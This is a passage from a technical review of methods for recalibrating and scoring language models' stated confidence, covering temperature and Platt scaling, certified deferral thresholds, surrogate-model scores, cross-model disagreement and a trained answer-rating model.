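The obvious shortcut is to use the stated probabilities where the temperature formula expects logits. A temperature of 1 should leave them unchanged, but it gives

$$\frac{e^{0.99}}{e^{0.99} + e^{0.01}} = \frac{2.691}{2.691 + 1.010} = 0.73$$

so (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.73, 0.27). The mistake is to apply softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. They all lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials differ by a factor of at most $e$, and with $K$ labels no result can exceed $e/(K-1+e)$. That ceiling is 0.73 for two labels, 0.35 for six and 0.04 for sixty.

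The repair is to take logarithms first. If the probabilities $p_i$ came from logits $z_i$, then

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the same for every label, and softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs. The logarithms can therefore stand in for the logits:

$$\text{softmax}(\log p / T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 now returns 0.99. A temperature of 2 takes square roots, 0.995 and 0.1, and gives 0.995/1.095 = 0.91.

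Wang and colleagues describe the logarithms as an approximation, because nobody can recover the missing constant. The constant makes no difference to temperature scaling, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that scaling the logarithms gives the same results as scaling the logits. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) had already recommended logarithms for classifiers whose logits are unavailable. Tian and colleagues had also used the same operation on GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. They raised each stated probability to a fitted power $\beta$ and rescaled the results to add up to one, which is temperature scaling with $\beta = 1/T$.

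Unlike softmax outputs, the probabilities a model states may not add up to one, and some may be exactly zero. Mixtral's added up to one in only 58% to 75% of its replies, depending on the test, but the formula rescales them anyway. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Wang and colleagues added $10^{-9}$ to every probability.

For a model that often states 100%, the correction depends heavily on that tiny number, which somebody picked for convenience. At a temperature of 2, a stated 0.99 falls to 0.91, but a stated 1.00 falls only to 0.99997. Adding 0.001 instead would bring the 1.00 down to 0.97.

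### Results for Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral

Wang and colleagues used separate labelled examples to fit one temperature for each combination of model and test. In IMDB, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. In Emotion, it chooses among six emotions, and in Massive, among 60 kinds of request to a voice assistant. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label, and is the same penalty that classifiers minimize in training.

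| Test | Model | Fitted $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Claude 2 | 1.12 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| IMDB | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| IMDB | Mixtral | 1.39 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.334 | 0.276 |
| Emotion | Claude 2 | 1.26 | 0.071 | 0.033 | 1.505 | 1.450 |
| Emotion | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 2.106 | 2.301 |
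| Emotion | Mixtral | 1.75 | 0.169 | 0.049 | 2.637 | 1.979 |
| Massive | Claude 2 | 1.53 | 0.145 | 0.072 | 3.205 | 2.301 |
| Massive | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.67 | 0.111 | 0.078 | 2.762 | 1.806 |
| Massive | Mixtral | 1.65 | 0.153 | 0.100 | 3.374 | 2.458 |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. ECE fell in all nine cases. The largest relative improvement was for Claude 3 on IMDB, from 5.2% to 1.0%. Claude 3 had been underconfident there, and a temperature below 1 raised its confidence.

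Temperature scaling halved Claude 3's ECE on Emotion but made its log loss worse. Of the stated probabilities, ECE uses only the one for the chosen label, whereas log loss uses the one for the correct label. The log loss probably rose because Claude 3 sometimes gave the correct emotion a probability of zero, which the code replaced with $10^{-9}$. Each such example would have a log loss of about 21 before scaling and about 25 after scaling with a temperature of 0.83. Giving all six emotions equal probability would have produced a log loss of 1.79, which is lower than Claude 3's before or after scaling. The worse log loss is acceptable if an operator only wants to know whether to trust the top label, but not if the operator also uses the other labels' probabilities.

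Wang and colleagues compared the double softmax, with its own fitted temperature, to the repaired method on the examples for which all three models gave usable replies. The double softmax had a lower log loss in all nine cases and a lower ECE in five. They still reject the procedure as incorrect because it needed temperatures of 0.16 to 0.37, and an overconfident model should need one above 1.

That objection is about how to interpret the temperature, and it is a weak reason to prefer worse probabilities. With two labels, the double softmax turns a stated $p$ into $1/(1+e^{-(2p-1)/T})$, which is simply a different curve. At a temperature of 0.3, the result never exceeds 0.97, so a stated 100% is lowered without an arbitrary constant. This probably explains the method's lower log loss. The double softmax does harm when nobody fits the temperature, or when someone interprets a value of 0.3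 as a sign of underconfidence.

### A temperature cannot cross 50%

Most questions don't come with a list of labels. The model writes one answer and one number $p$, and the only two outcomes left are "right", with probability $p$, and "wrong", with probability $1-p$. Temperature scaling then becomes

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

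The logit of 0.5 is zero, and every confidence above 0.5 has a positive logit. Dividing a positive logit by a positive temperature leaves it positive, so the new confidence is still above 0.5.

Suppose a model states 80% for answers that are right 30% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers the 80% to 67%, a temperature of 10 lowers it to 53%, and no temperature gets it below 50%. Platt scaling adds an intercept $b$, giving $p' = \sigma(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = -2.23$, it turns 80% into 30%.

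This limit rarely matters for classifiers with many labels, since a high temperature spreads the probability over all of them and the top label's probability can fall as low as $1/K$. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, among methods that apply a linear map to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the predicted label, which is a good reason to use it for a classifier. But when the two outcomes are "right" and "wrong", a probability falling below 50% leaves the answer unchanged and only marks it as probably wrong. Users need that correction, and temperature scaling can't make it.

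Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, turns the limit into a floor on ECE. If a model states more than 50% on every answer and its accuracy $a$ is below 50%, its average confidence stays above 0.5 at any temperature. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so

$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - a$$

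Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA. In eight of the 22 pairs of model and test, the best temperature was 100, the highest Shen tried. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, which puts the floor at 0.276, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.060. In the paper's table, three of the eight pairs were 1.5 to 3 percentage points above the floor after temperature scaling, although Shen writes that all eight came within one point of it.

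*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives similar figures for free-form questions. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE was 0.568 before recalibration, 0.302 after temperature scaling and 0.008 after Platt scaling. On MMLU, where the same model's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy, temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026). In Shen's table, Platt scaling had the lower ECE in 15 of the 22 pairs and temperature scaling in six, with one tie. Platt scaling's intercept helps when a model is confidently wrong most of the time, and otherwise makes little difference.

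GPT-3.5-Turbo fits this pattern too. Rescaling its single stated number on TruthfulQA lowered ECE from 0.389 to 0.256, which is still very high. On TriviaQA, where the number was already well calibrated, rescaling raised ECE slightly, from 0.068 to 0.076 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 0.024 to 0.038 for GPT-4. Tian and colleagues chose the power that minimized log loss, which doesn't guarantee a lower ECE.

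### Order and ties survive recalibration

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, don't change how answers rank by confidence or which answers are tied. Thresholding can therefore select the same sets of answers before and after recalibration, so AUROC and the selective accuracy curve don't change.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows this with much newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On 1,953 answers to hard questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034, while AUROC stayed at 0.610. The Brier score improved from 0.326 to 0.232, but stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The recalibrated probabilities were therefore well calibrated but gave users little help in identifying which answers to doubt.

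Isotonic regression did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.009 and an AUROC of 0.644. It can change the ranking by creating ties, because its output only has to be non-decreasing. When answers at 95% turn out to be less accurate than those at 90%, it gives both groups the same value, which improves AUROC because a tie scores better than a wrong order. But merging groups also leaves fewer thresholds. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one, so an operator could not separate any answers.

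Ties are easier to reduce by changing the prompt than by adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards. Wang and colleagues noticed that models mostly gave one decimal place, which allows only eleven values, so they asked Claude 3 for two decimal places on IMDB. Its probabilities spread out and the precision-recall curve became smoother, but ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.018. The new wording also reversed a few judgements. For two reviews, the stated probability of "positive" dropped from 0.9 to 0.15.

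### Giving each level its measured accuracy

When a model states only a few confidence values, an operator can replace each value with its measured accuracy instead of fitting a curve. This is histogram binning with one bin per level. Tian and colleagues did the same for GPT-3.5-Turbo's phrases when they replaced survey values with held-out accuracies. In the 100-answer example, 57 of the 60 answers at 95% were correct, so 0.95 stays unchanged. Only 24 of the 40 answers at 80% were correct, so 0.80 becomes 0.60. ECE falls from 0.08 to zero, and AUROC stays at 0.773.

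Recalibrated probabilities can change decisions. The earlier penalties of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for deferring put the threshold at 0.7. With the recalibrated probabilities, the system defers the 40 doubtful questions, and its total penalty falls from 19 to 15.

But the zero ECE overstates the improvement, because the correction was tested on the same 100 answers used to fit it. An accuracy of 0.60 measured on 40 answers has a standard error of 0.077, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. The threshold of 0.7 is inside that range, so 40 labels are too few to tell whether deferring is right. Even if the true accuracies were 0.95 and 0.60, tables built from new samples of this size would be off by about 0.04 on average, half the original error. Reducing the standard error at the 80% level to 0.03 would take about 270 labelled answers at that level alone.

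Coarse confidence has one theoretical advantage here. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that a recalibration method can guarantee calibration for every possible data distribution only if its scores fall into a countable number of levels. Platt and temperature scaling of a continuous score don't meet this condition. A classifier's user has to create levels by binning, which is unnecessary when a language model writes only 80%, 90% or 95%. The guarantee covers the average accuracy at each level, but not how answers within a level differ.

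Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, used a Venn–Abers predictor, a version of isotonic regression that returns a range. It fits the map twice for each new answer, once as if the outcome were positive and once as if it were negative. Its ECE stayed low over a wide range of temperatures when Llama 2 answered yes-or-no questions. They used token scores, but the method works with any score. For a new answer at 80% in the 100-answer example, it would return 24/41 and 25/41, or 0.585 and 0.610. The gap between them shows how much one more label could move the estimate. It is much smaller than the standard error, so it isn't a margin of error.

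Phrases need one more step because readers disagree about what they mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents an expression of confidence as a Beta distribution over values from 0 to 1, with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$ that is higher when readers agree more. Platt scaling then changes the mean but not the concentration, which corrects the phrase's average meaning while keeping its vagueness. For example, a phrase with a mean of 0.75 and a concentration of 20 has parameters $\alpha = \mu\kappa = 15$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa = 5$. Lowering the mean to 0.60 changes them to 12 and 8. In that paper, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning.

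### How many labels, and from where

A more flexible map takes more labelled examples to fit. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), reaching a calibration error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples for a fitted curve and $B/\epsilon^2$ for a table with $B$ bins. The curve has this advantage only if some curve of its type fits the data, and temperature scaling often can't fit stated confidence.

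Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, reported how many labelled examples were needed to recalibrate Laya, a classifier that chooses from a list of options supplied by the user. They grouped the questions by type and number of options. Temperature scaling needed about 10 labelled examples per group, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error. Very small samples carry another risk. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if every labelled answer happens to be correct, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every answer.

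Khan and Misri also show why the examples have to match the questions. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall ECE was 0.073. Using a single temperature for all questions raised it to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group cut the average ECE within groups from 0.143 to 0.073.

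The temperature needed to calibrate stated confidence also varies between tests. In Shen's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 model-test pairs where a temperature could work at all, a single shared temperature left an average ECE of 0.157. Fitting one for each test hardly helped (0.155), but fitting one for each pair reduced it to 0.072. Because stated confidence responds so weakly to difficulty, a map fitted on one set of questions mostly reflects how hard those questions were.

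### Certified deferral

A recalibrated threshold still doesn't guarantee an error rate. If a system answers 100 test questions and gets 8 wrong, its true error rate could well be above 10%. Shen therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial bound, to certify a threshold before the system goes into use.

Suppose a threshold keeps $n$ labelled answers and $k$ of them are wrong. The bound $U$ is the error rate at which seeing $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

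$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the true error rate is below $U$ in at least 95% of such samples. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by chance, so with $G$ candidates Shen replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/G$. The system then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the permitted error rate. If no threshold qualifies, it defers every question.

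This is strict. With 20 candidates (about the average number of levels in Shen's experiments) and all 200 labelled answers kept, a 10% error rate can be certified only if at most 8 answers are wrong. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.2% on the ARC test questions, so it would typically make about 16 errors in 200 answers and fail, even though its error rate is below 10%.

| Permitted error rate | Pairs certified | Model and test | Questions answered | Error rate on those |
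|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 of 22 | Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| | | Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |
| 10% | 0 of 22 | | | |

In the two ARC cases, the models already had error rates of 8% and 12% on all questions, so they needed little deferral. Stated confidence was decisive only on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 21.5% of questions and got under the limit by deferring more than half of them. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 across the 22 pairs, so for most models stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With 200 labels, chance also affects which models get a certificate. Gemma3-12B was slightly more accurate on ARC than Qwen2.5-7B (89.2% against 87.9%) but got no certificate.

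The guarantee holds only if future questions are drawn independently from the same source as the labelled ones, so it does not carry over to a different task. Shen tested five models on TruthfulQA using thresholds chosen on ARC to limit the error rate to 20%. All five exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Shen takes the candidate thresholds from the confidence values in the labelled set and argues that this is safe because the choice ignores which answers were right. But *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), which uses a similar certificate to decide when a compressed medical model may answer, claims an exact guarantee only when the candidates and the bounds come from separate data. When a model states its confidence in round numbers, an operator can avoid this problem by fixing the candidates at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 before collecting any data.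 Using five candidates instead of 20 also raises the number of errors allowed in the 200-answer example from 8 to 10.

### Adding information to the score

A method needs more than the stated confidence to distinguish between two answers that a model gives with 95% confidence. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is correct from whatever scores the user already has and the language model's record on similar questions.

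The method splits a set of labelled questions into a reference set and a training set. For each new question, it finds the 20 most similar questions in the reference set by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It records which of the 20 the model got right and how similar each one is to the new question. It uses the training set to train a logistic regression or a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on these features and the existing scores.

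This also solves a problem with sampling scores that aren't probabilities. The entropy of 20 sampled answers can rank questions, but an entropy of 1.2 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. Logistic regression turns it into one in the same way as Platt scaling, only with several inputs:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_m s_m + b)$$

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The stated confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and the sampling score is the best of several scores computed from 20 extra replies.

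| | CommonsenseQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.632 |
| AUROC, sampling score | 0.645 | 0.709 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| AUROC, classifier with sampling scores | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.911 | 0.782 |
| AUROC, classifier without extra replies | 0.747 | 0.735 | 0.894 | 0.667 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.069 | 0.322 | 0.021 | 0.325 |
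| ECE, stated confidence with a temperature | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.183 |
| ECE, classifier with sampling scores | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.040 |

The full classifier ranked answers better than either kind of score on all four tests. Across GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, it had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. For calibration alone, rescaling with a single temperature did as well or better on three of the four tests. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where a temperature left an ECE of 0.183, possibly because many stated probabilities above 50% needed to go below it.

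Much of the improvement in ranking comes from the 20 extra replies. Without them, the classifier outperformed stated confidence by 0.035 on SimpleQA and 0.020 on Natural Questions, and made almost no difference on the other two tests. The record on similar questions shows which topics the model often gets wrong, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, Platt scaling applied to either the stated confidence or the best sampling score alone. Without it, the table can't show how much of the improvement on SimpleQA needed a reference set and how much needed only an intercept. Mbacke and colleagues also report the best AUROC and the best ECE for each method separately, so the two figures may come from different classifiers.

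The method also needs far more labels than a simple curve, and every new task needs its own classifier. The four sets had between 4,326 and 10,000 questions, while Shen used 200 for each test. A company that has already graded thousands of answers to evaluate its system can reuse them at almost no extra cost. A company with only 200 graded answers has enough to fit a Platt curve.

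## Using a second model's probabilities

Mbacke and colleagues' classifier got much of its improvement from 20 extra replies by the main model. A different model can also supply the extra information if users can read its token probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar tried this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (November 2023), when GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 returned only text. They took the answers from these models and the confidence from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 is the surrogate model because its probabilities stand in for those the main model doesn't return.

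### Llama 2's confidence in its own answer

Shrivastava and colleagues used up to 250 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, MedQA (medical licensing exams) and eight MMLU subjects, from law to abstract algebra. The main model picked an option and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. Llama 2 answered the same question separately, and the probability it gave its own answer became the surrogate score. Because every answer is one of a few listed options, Llama 2 works much like a classifier, and differences in wording don't matter.

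The surrogate score is Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, which may differ from the main model's answer. If GPT-4 picks B and Llama 2 picks C with probability 0.9, GPT-4's answer gets a score of 0.9, even though Llama 2 gave B at most 0.1. The score doesn't depend on GPT-4's answer, so it can only measure how easy the question is.

The table gives averages over the twelve tests. The last two columns combine the surrogate score with stated confidence, as explained below.

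| Main model (accuracy) | Measure | Stated | Surrogate | Tie-breaking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (58.1%) | Selective accuracy area | 0.590 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| | AUROC | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 (65.5%) | Selective accuracy area | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.772 |
| | AUROC | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 (73.5%) | Selective accuracy area | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
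| | AUROC | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.692 | 0.699 |

Shrivastava and colleagues broke ties at random when they computed the area, so a score couldn't gain just by having fewer ties. At GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy, a useless score would have an area of about 0.58 and a perfect one about 0.90. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stated confidence was close to useless, with an area of 0.590. Llama 2's score raised the area to 0.719 without changing any answers.

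GPT-4 gained much less from the surrogate. Its area improved on nine of the twelve tests, but its average AUROC rose by only 0.011. AUROC fell on four tests, including MedQA (from 0.716 to 0.666) and TruthfulQA (from 0.665 to below 0.55).

The surrogate score was also poorly calibrated for GPT-4, with an ECE of 0.242 compared with 0.164 for stated confidence. On OpenbookQA, Llama 2's average confidence was about 0.57, judging by the reported errors. That was too low for Llama 2, which got 81% right, and much too low for GPT-4, which got 94% right. An operator therefore has to recalibrate the surrogate score on the main model's labelled answers before using it as a probability.

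### Breaking ties with 0.1% of the surrogate's score

GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight values in total, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 values. Shrivastava and colleagues combined the two scores in a weighted average:

$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_M + \alpha\,C_S$$

Here $C_M$ is the main model's stated confidence, $C_S$ is the surrogate's score and $\alpha$ is the surrogate's weight. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the surrogate has almost no effect except where stated confidences are equal. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for three answers:

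| Answer | Stated by GPT-4 | Llama 2's score | Combined, $\alpha = 0.001$ | Combined, $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90005 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.89970 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.89940 | 0.66 |

The three answers are now ranked, so an operator can set a threshold between any two of them. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 stays below all three when $\alpha$ is 0.001, because its combined score can't exceed 0.8002. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, a Llama 2 score of 0.95 would raise that answer's combined score to 0.86, above the second and third answers.

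The weights that gave the best average results on the twelve tests were 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude 1.3. The mixture was evaluated on the same tests, so its figures may be slightly too favourable. Tie-breaking has no weight to tune and still achieved 86% of the mixture's gain in area for GPT-4.

The size of the gain depends on how many answers tie. If a share $t$ of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, and the surrogate puts the right answer first in a share $r$ of those, tie-breaking raises AUROC by

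$$t\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rise was 0.194. If Llama 2 ordered the tied pairs as well as it ordered all pairs ($r = 0.708$), about 93% of the pairs were tied, so GPT-3.5-Turbo gave almost everything the same confidence. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 29% tied pairs.

The second model can be fairly weak. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got only 47% of the questions right, but mixing in its probabilities kept 66% of the gain in GPT-4's area. The second model doesn't need to return probabilities, either. Customers who saw only text could combine the confidences that GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 stated, which raised GPT-4's AUROC by 0.03.

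### Why difficulty carries over from one model to another

Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation assumes that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and that a model spreads its probability over more options when a question is hard for it. If both are true, GPT-4 should make mistakes more often on questions where Llama 2's confidence is low.

They supported the first premise by recording which questions each model got right. The correlation with GPT-4's record was 0.39 for the large Llama 2 and 0.19 for the small one, and the large one was the better surrogate. Llama 2's AUROC on its own answers was 0.738, which is consistent with the second premise.

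A rough calculation shows whether these two facts are enough. Suppose Llama 2's score carried information about GPT-4 only through whether Llama 2 itself was right. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{GPT-4}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{Llama 2}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d$$

where $d$ is how much more often Llama 2 is right on questions that GPT-4 gets right than on those it gets wrong. The correlation of 0.39 and the two models' accuracies put $d$ at about 0.43, which predicts an AUROC of 0.60. The measured value was 0.657. Llama 2's probabilities therefore seem to reflect a question's difficulty beyond whether Llama 2 happened to answer it correctly, as Shrivastava and colleagues suggest.

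The surrogate's advantage over stated confidence shrank as the main model got stronger, from 0.194 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.034 for Claude 1.3 and 0.011 for GPT-4. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, most of the decline came from a 0.132 rise in the AUROC of stated confidence, but the surrogate's AUROC also fell, from 0.708 to 0.657. The explanation predicts this fall, because a model that can solve most of the questions that are hard for Llama 2 will make more of its mistakes on other questions. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that an old surrogate would be of little use with a much stronger main model.

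Using a stronger surrogate may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on MMLU questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. If the surrogate is confident in the same wrong answer as the main model, that answer will get a high confidence score.

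### Checking the main model's answer

A second model can also assess the answer the main model actually gave. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) passed each answer through a second model and measured how improbable its tokens were:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each of the $T$ tokens in the first model's answer. The score is the inverse of the length-normalized probability, so a high value suggests an error. In one example, a Llama model wrongly answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability. The method takes one pass through the second model, without generating any text.

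On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for a score from the first model's own token probabilities. On TriviaQA without a supporting passage, it did slightly worse than the first model's own score (0.750 compared with 0.779). Wording is again a problem for free-form answers, since the second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer only because it would have phrased the answer differently.

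*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used LLaMA's token probabilities to find false sentences in biographical passages written by GPT-3, and this worked noticeably worse than using GPT-3's own probabilities. Gorbett and Jana's second models were always at least as accurate as the first, so their results don't show whether an open model can check the answers of a stronger closed one.

Comparing the meaning of whole answers avoids the wording problem and requires only text. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds how much a model's sampled answers differ from each other to how much further they are from other models' answers. The differences among the model's own samples cancel in the sum, so the score is the average dissimilarity between its answers and those of the other models. Compared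 with using only each model's own samples, this score raised AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparison with other models can reveal a mistake that one model repeats in every sample, unless the other models make it too.

### Pinocchio: training the second model to rate answers

The second models in these methods were not trained for the task. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Generalized Correctness Models*, after finding that models have little advantage in predicting their own mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge answers, and Qwen2.5-72B was better at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right. They then trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. Its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's answers was 0.890, compared with 0.857 when they trained it on that model's answers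 alone.

Hayes and colleagues applied this approach to current commercial models in September 2026. Their system, Pinocchio, is a small open model that takes as input the question, the answer, and optionally the names of the test and the model that wrote the answer. The prompt gives two options for whether the answer is correct, (i) for no and (ii) for yes, and the softmax probability of (ii) is the score. Pinocchio is therefore a two-label classifier whose score is continuous even when the main model's stated confidence is coarse.

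The rating model was trained on 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 hard tests. The answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Training took two to three hours on four graphics processors, and rating an answer takes about 0.1 seconds on one processor. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters ranked answers about as well as the main version, which has 8 billion. For most users who wanted to train their own version, collecting graded answers would cost more than the computing.

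The table gives the AUROC of Pinocchio and the main baselines on held-out questions.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 |
| Stated confidence combined with answer length | 0.649 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 |
| Answer length | 0.566 |
| GPT-5-mini asked to judge the answer | 0.532 |
| Agreement with five samples from Qwen3-VL-8B (text questions only) | 0.466 |

The per-model results for the baselines cover only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, so they are weak evidence about stated confidence from the newest models. Pinocchio did about as well on the newest models, with an AUROC of 0.856 on held-out answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3.

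GPT-5-mini's poor result as a judge suggests that Pinocchio's training matters more than its size. Gorbett and Jana also found that asking an untrained second model whether an answer was right was barely better than chance on most tests.

Agreement with the small Qwen model did slightly worse than chance, but this is a poor test of comparing models because Hayes and colleagues counted answers as agreeing only if their texts matched exactly after minor clean-up. That probably misses most agreement between long answers. Sampling the main model itself didn't help on the hard tests either. Agreement in meaning among ten samples from LLaMA-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.477 there, while the similar entropy score reached 0.740 on TriviaQA. None of the baselines used a second model's token probabilities the way Shrivastava and colleagues did, so the comparison doesn't show how well an up-to-date version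 of their surrogate would work.

### Difficulty, test names and the answer itself

Part of Pinocchio's advantage comes from its prompt, which names the test each question belongs to. Stated confidence is produced without that information. Accuracy ranged from 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, to 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. A score that gave every answer the accuracy of its test would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on these data, well above all the baselines in the table. Without the names of the test and the model, Pinocchio's AUROC fell to 0.813.

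Its AUROC within a single test averaged 0.793, which is a better guide for a company whose questions are all of one kind. Scores on individual tests ranged from 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of mathematics, coding and reasoning, to 0.557 on the questions with images from Humanity's Last Exam.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether Pinocchio's scores depend on the answer or only on the question's difficulty. They took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly, and compared Pinocchio's scores for different answers to the same question. Its AUROC was 0.726. Llama 2's confidence in its own answer would get 0.5 on this test, because it would give every answer to a question the same score. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed Pinocchio's overall AUROC by less than 0.02, so its scores don't depend mainly on how tentative an answer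 sounds.

Pinocchio also worked on models whose answers it had never seen. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 over thirteen such models and was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained. This depended on including weaker models in the training data. On eleven of the thirteen models, Pinocchio averaged 0.814 when trained on all seven training models, but 0.649 when trained on only the four strongest. Strong models make fewer mistakes to learn from, and their mistakes may differ from those of weaker models.

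Pinocchio's probabilities transferred less well than its ranking. For four open models that were not in its training data, the average ECE was 0.259, and Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers per model lowered it to 0.076. Even for models it was trained on, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, it accepted between 27% and 35% of answers when the threshold was set to keep accuracy at 90%, which left the rest for people to check.

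## Confidence signals inside the model

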